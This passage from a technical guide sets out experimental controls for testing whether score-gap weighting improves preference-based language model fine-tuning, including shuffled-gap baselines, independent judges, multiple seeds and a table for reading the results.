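2. **Equalize the average weight.** Divide all the weights by their average over the whole training set. Dividing within each prompt would erase differences between prompts, as score normalization does. Adam cancels most of a constant factor, but the scale still matters if training includes a supervised loss or limits the size of the gradient.
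3. **Retune each loss.** Give every loss the same number of trials with different learning rates, and do the same for margins and temperatures. In *ξ-DPO*, the same percentile rule led to a margin of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.90 on another, so a value that works on one dataset may not suit the next.
4. **Shuffle the gaps.** Exchange gaps between prompts, but only among pairs that hold the same two places, such as first and third. The weights keep their spread and lose only the information about which particular pairs are far apart. For a softmax target, exchange the sorted scores of whole lists instead. This plays the same role as the random strengths in the ResponseRank experiments.
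5. **Add a rank-distance baseline.** Weight each pair by the number of places between its two responses. This needs lists of at least three.
6. **Use an independent judge.** The judge should come from a different model family than the scorer. Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o for both jobs and cite a measurement of the resulting favoritism, which averaged about 24 percent when judge and data source were the same model and 3 to 9 percent when they only shared a family.
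7. **Repeat with several seeds.** If runs of the same loss vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs of each loss give a 95 percent interval of about plus or minus 1.5 points on the difference. Many of the published gains are no larger than that. All runs should answer the same test prompts, so that the analysis can compare them prompt by prompt.
8. **Vary the amount of data.** Train separately on, for example, 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of the prompts. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) found that performance first rises with the amount of selected data and then levels off or falls, so a comparison at a single size can favor either method.

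The benchmark must also be sensitive to the labels. When Lee, Zhou and colleagues trained a policy on pairs whose preferred solution was wrong and rejected solution was right, its math scores still rose above the starting model's. All four combinations of right and wrong solutions scored between 71.9 and 73.0 percent. If scores on a benchmark barely change with the correctness of the answers, they are unlikely to change with the size of the gaps. A training run with reversed preferences would show whether a benchmark has this problem.

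| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Real gaps do no better than shuffled ones | Any lead over the rank-only loss comes from the form of the loss or from favoring certain places in the ranking |
| Real gaps beat shuffled ones but not the rank-only loss | The gaps are informative, but uneven weights cost as much as the information gains; a cap or a flatter function may help |
| Real gaps beat the rank-only loss but not rank distance | The order alone is enough, and the scores add nothing that the policy can use |
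| The lead appears only when the scorer is the judge | The policy has learned the scorer's errors and tastes |
| The lead disappears after retuning | The weights mainly changed the size of the training steps |
| The lead is large with little data and closes with more | The gaps reduce the amount of data needed |
| The lead persists after both curves have levelled off | The gaps lead to a better policy, not just faster learning |
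| Real gaps beat every baseline on wide pairs but lose on close ones | The loss trades fine distinctions for obvious ones, which may or may not suit the application |

Training four losses with five seeds each takes 20 full runs, plus the search for learning rates. The curve over data size adds 30 shorter runs if it covers three smaller sizes for the gap-aware and rank-only losses. A developer with a smaller budget can leave out the curve unless the aim is to save data. The shuffled control is worth keeping because it uses the same loss as training on the real gaps, with the same spread of weights and effective number of pairs.
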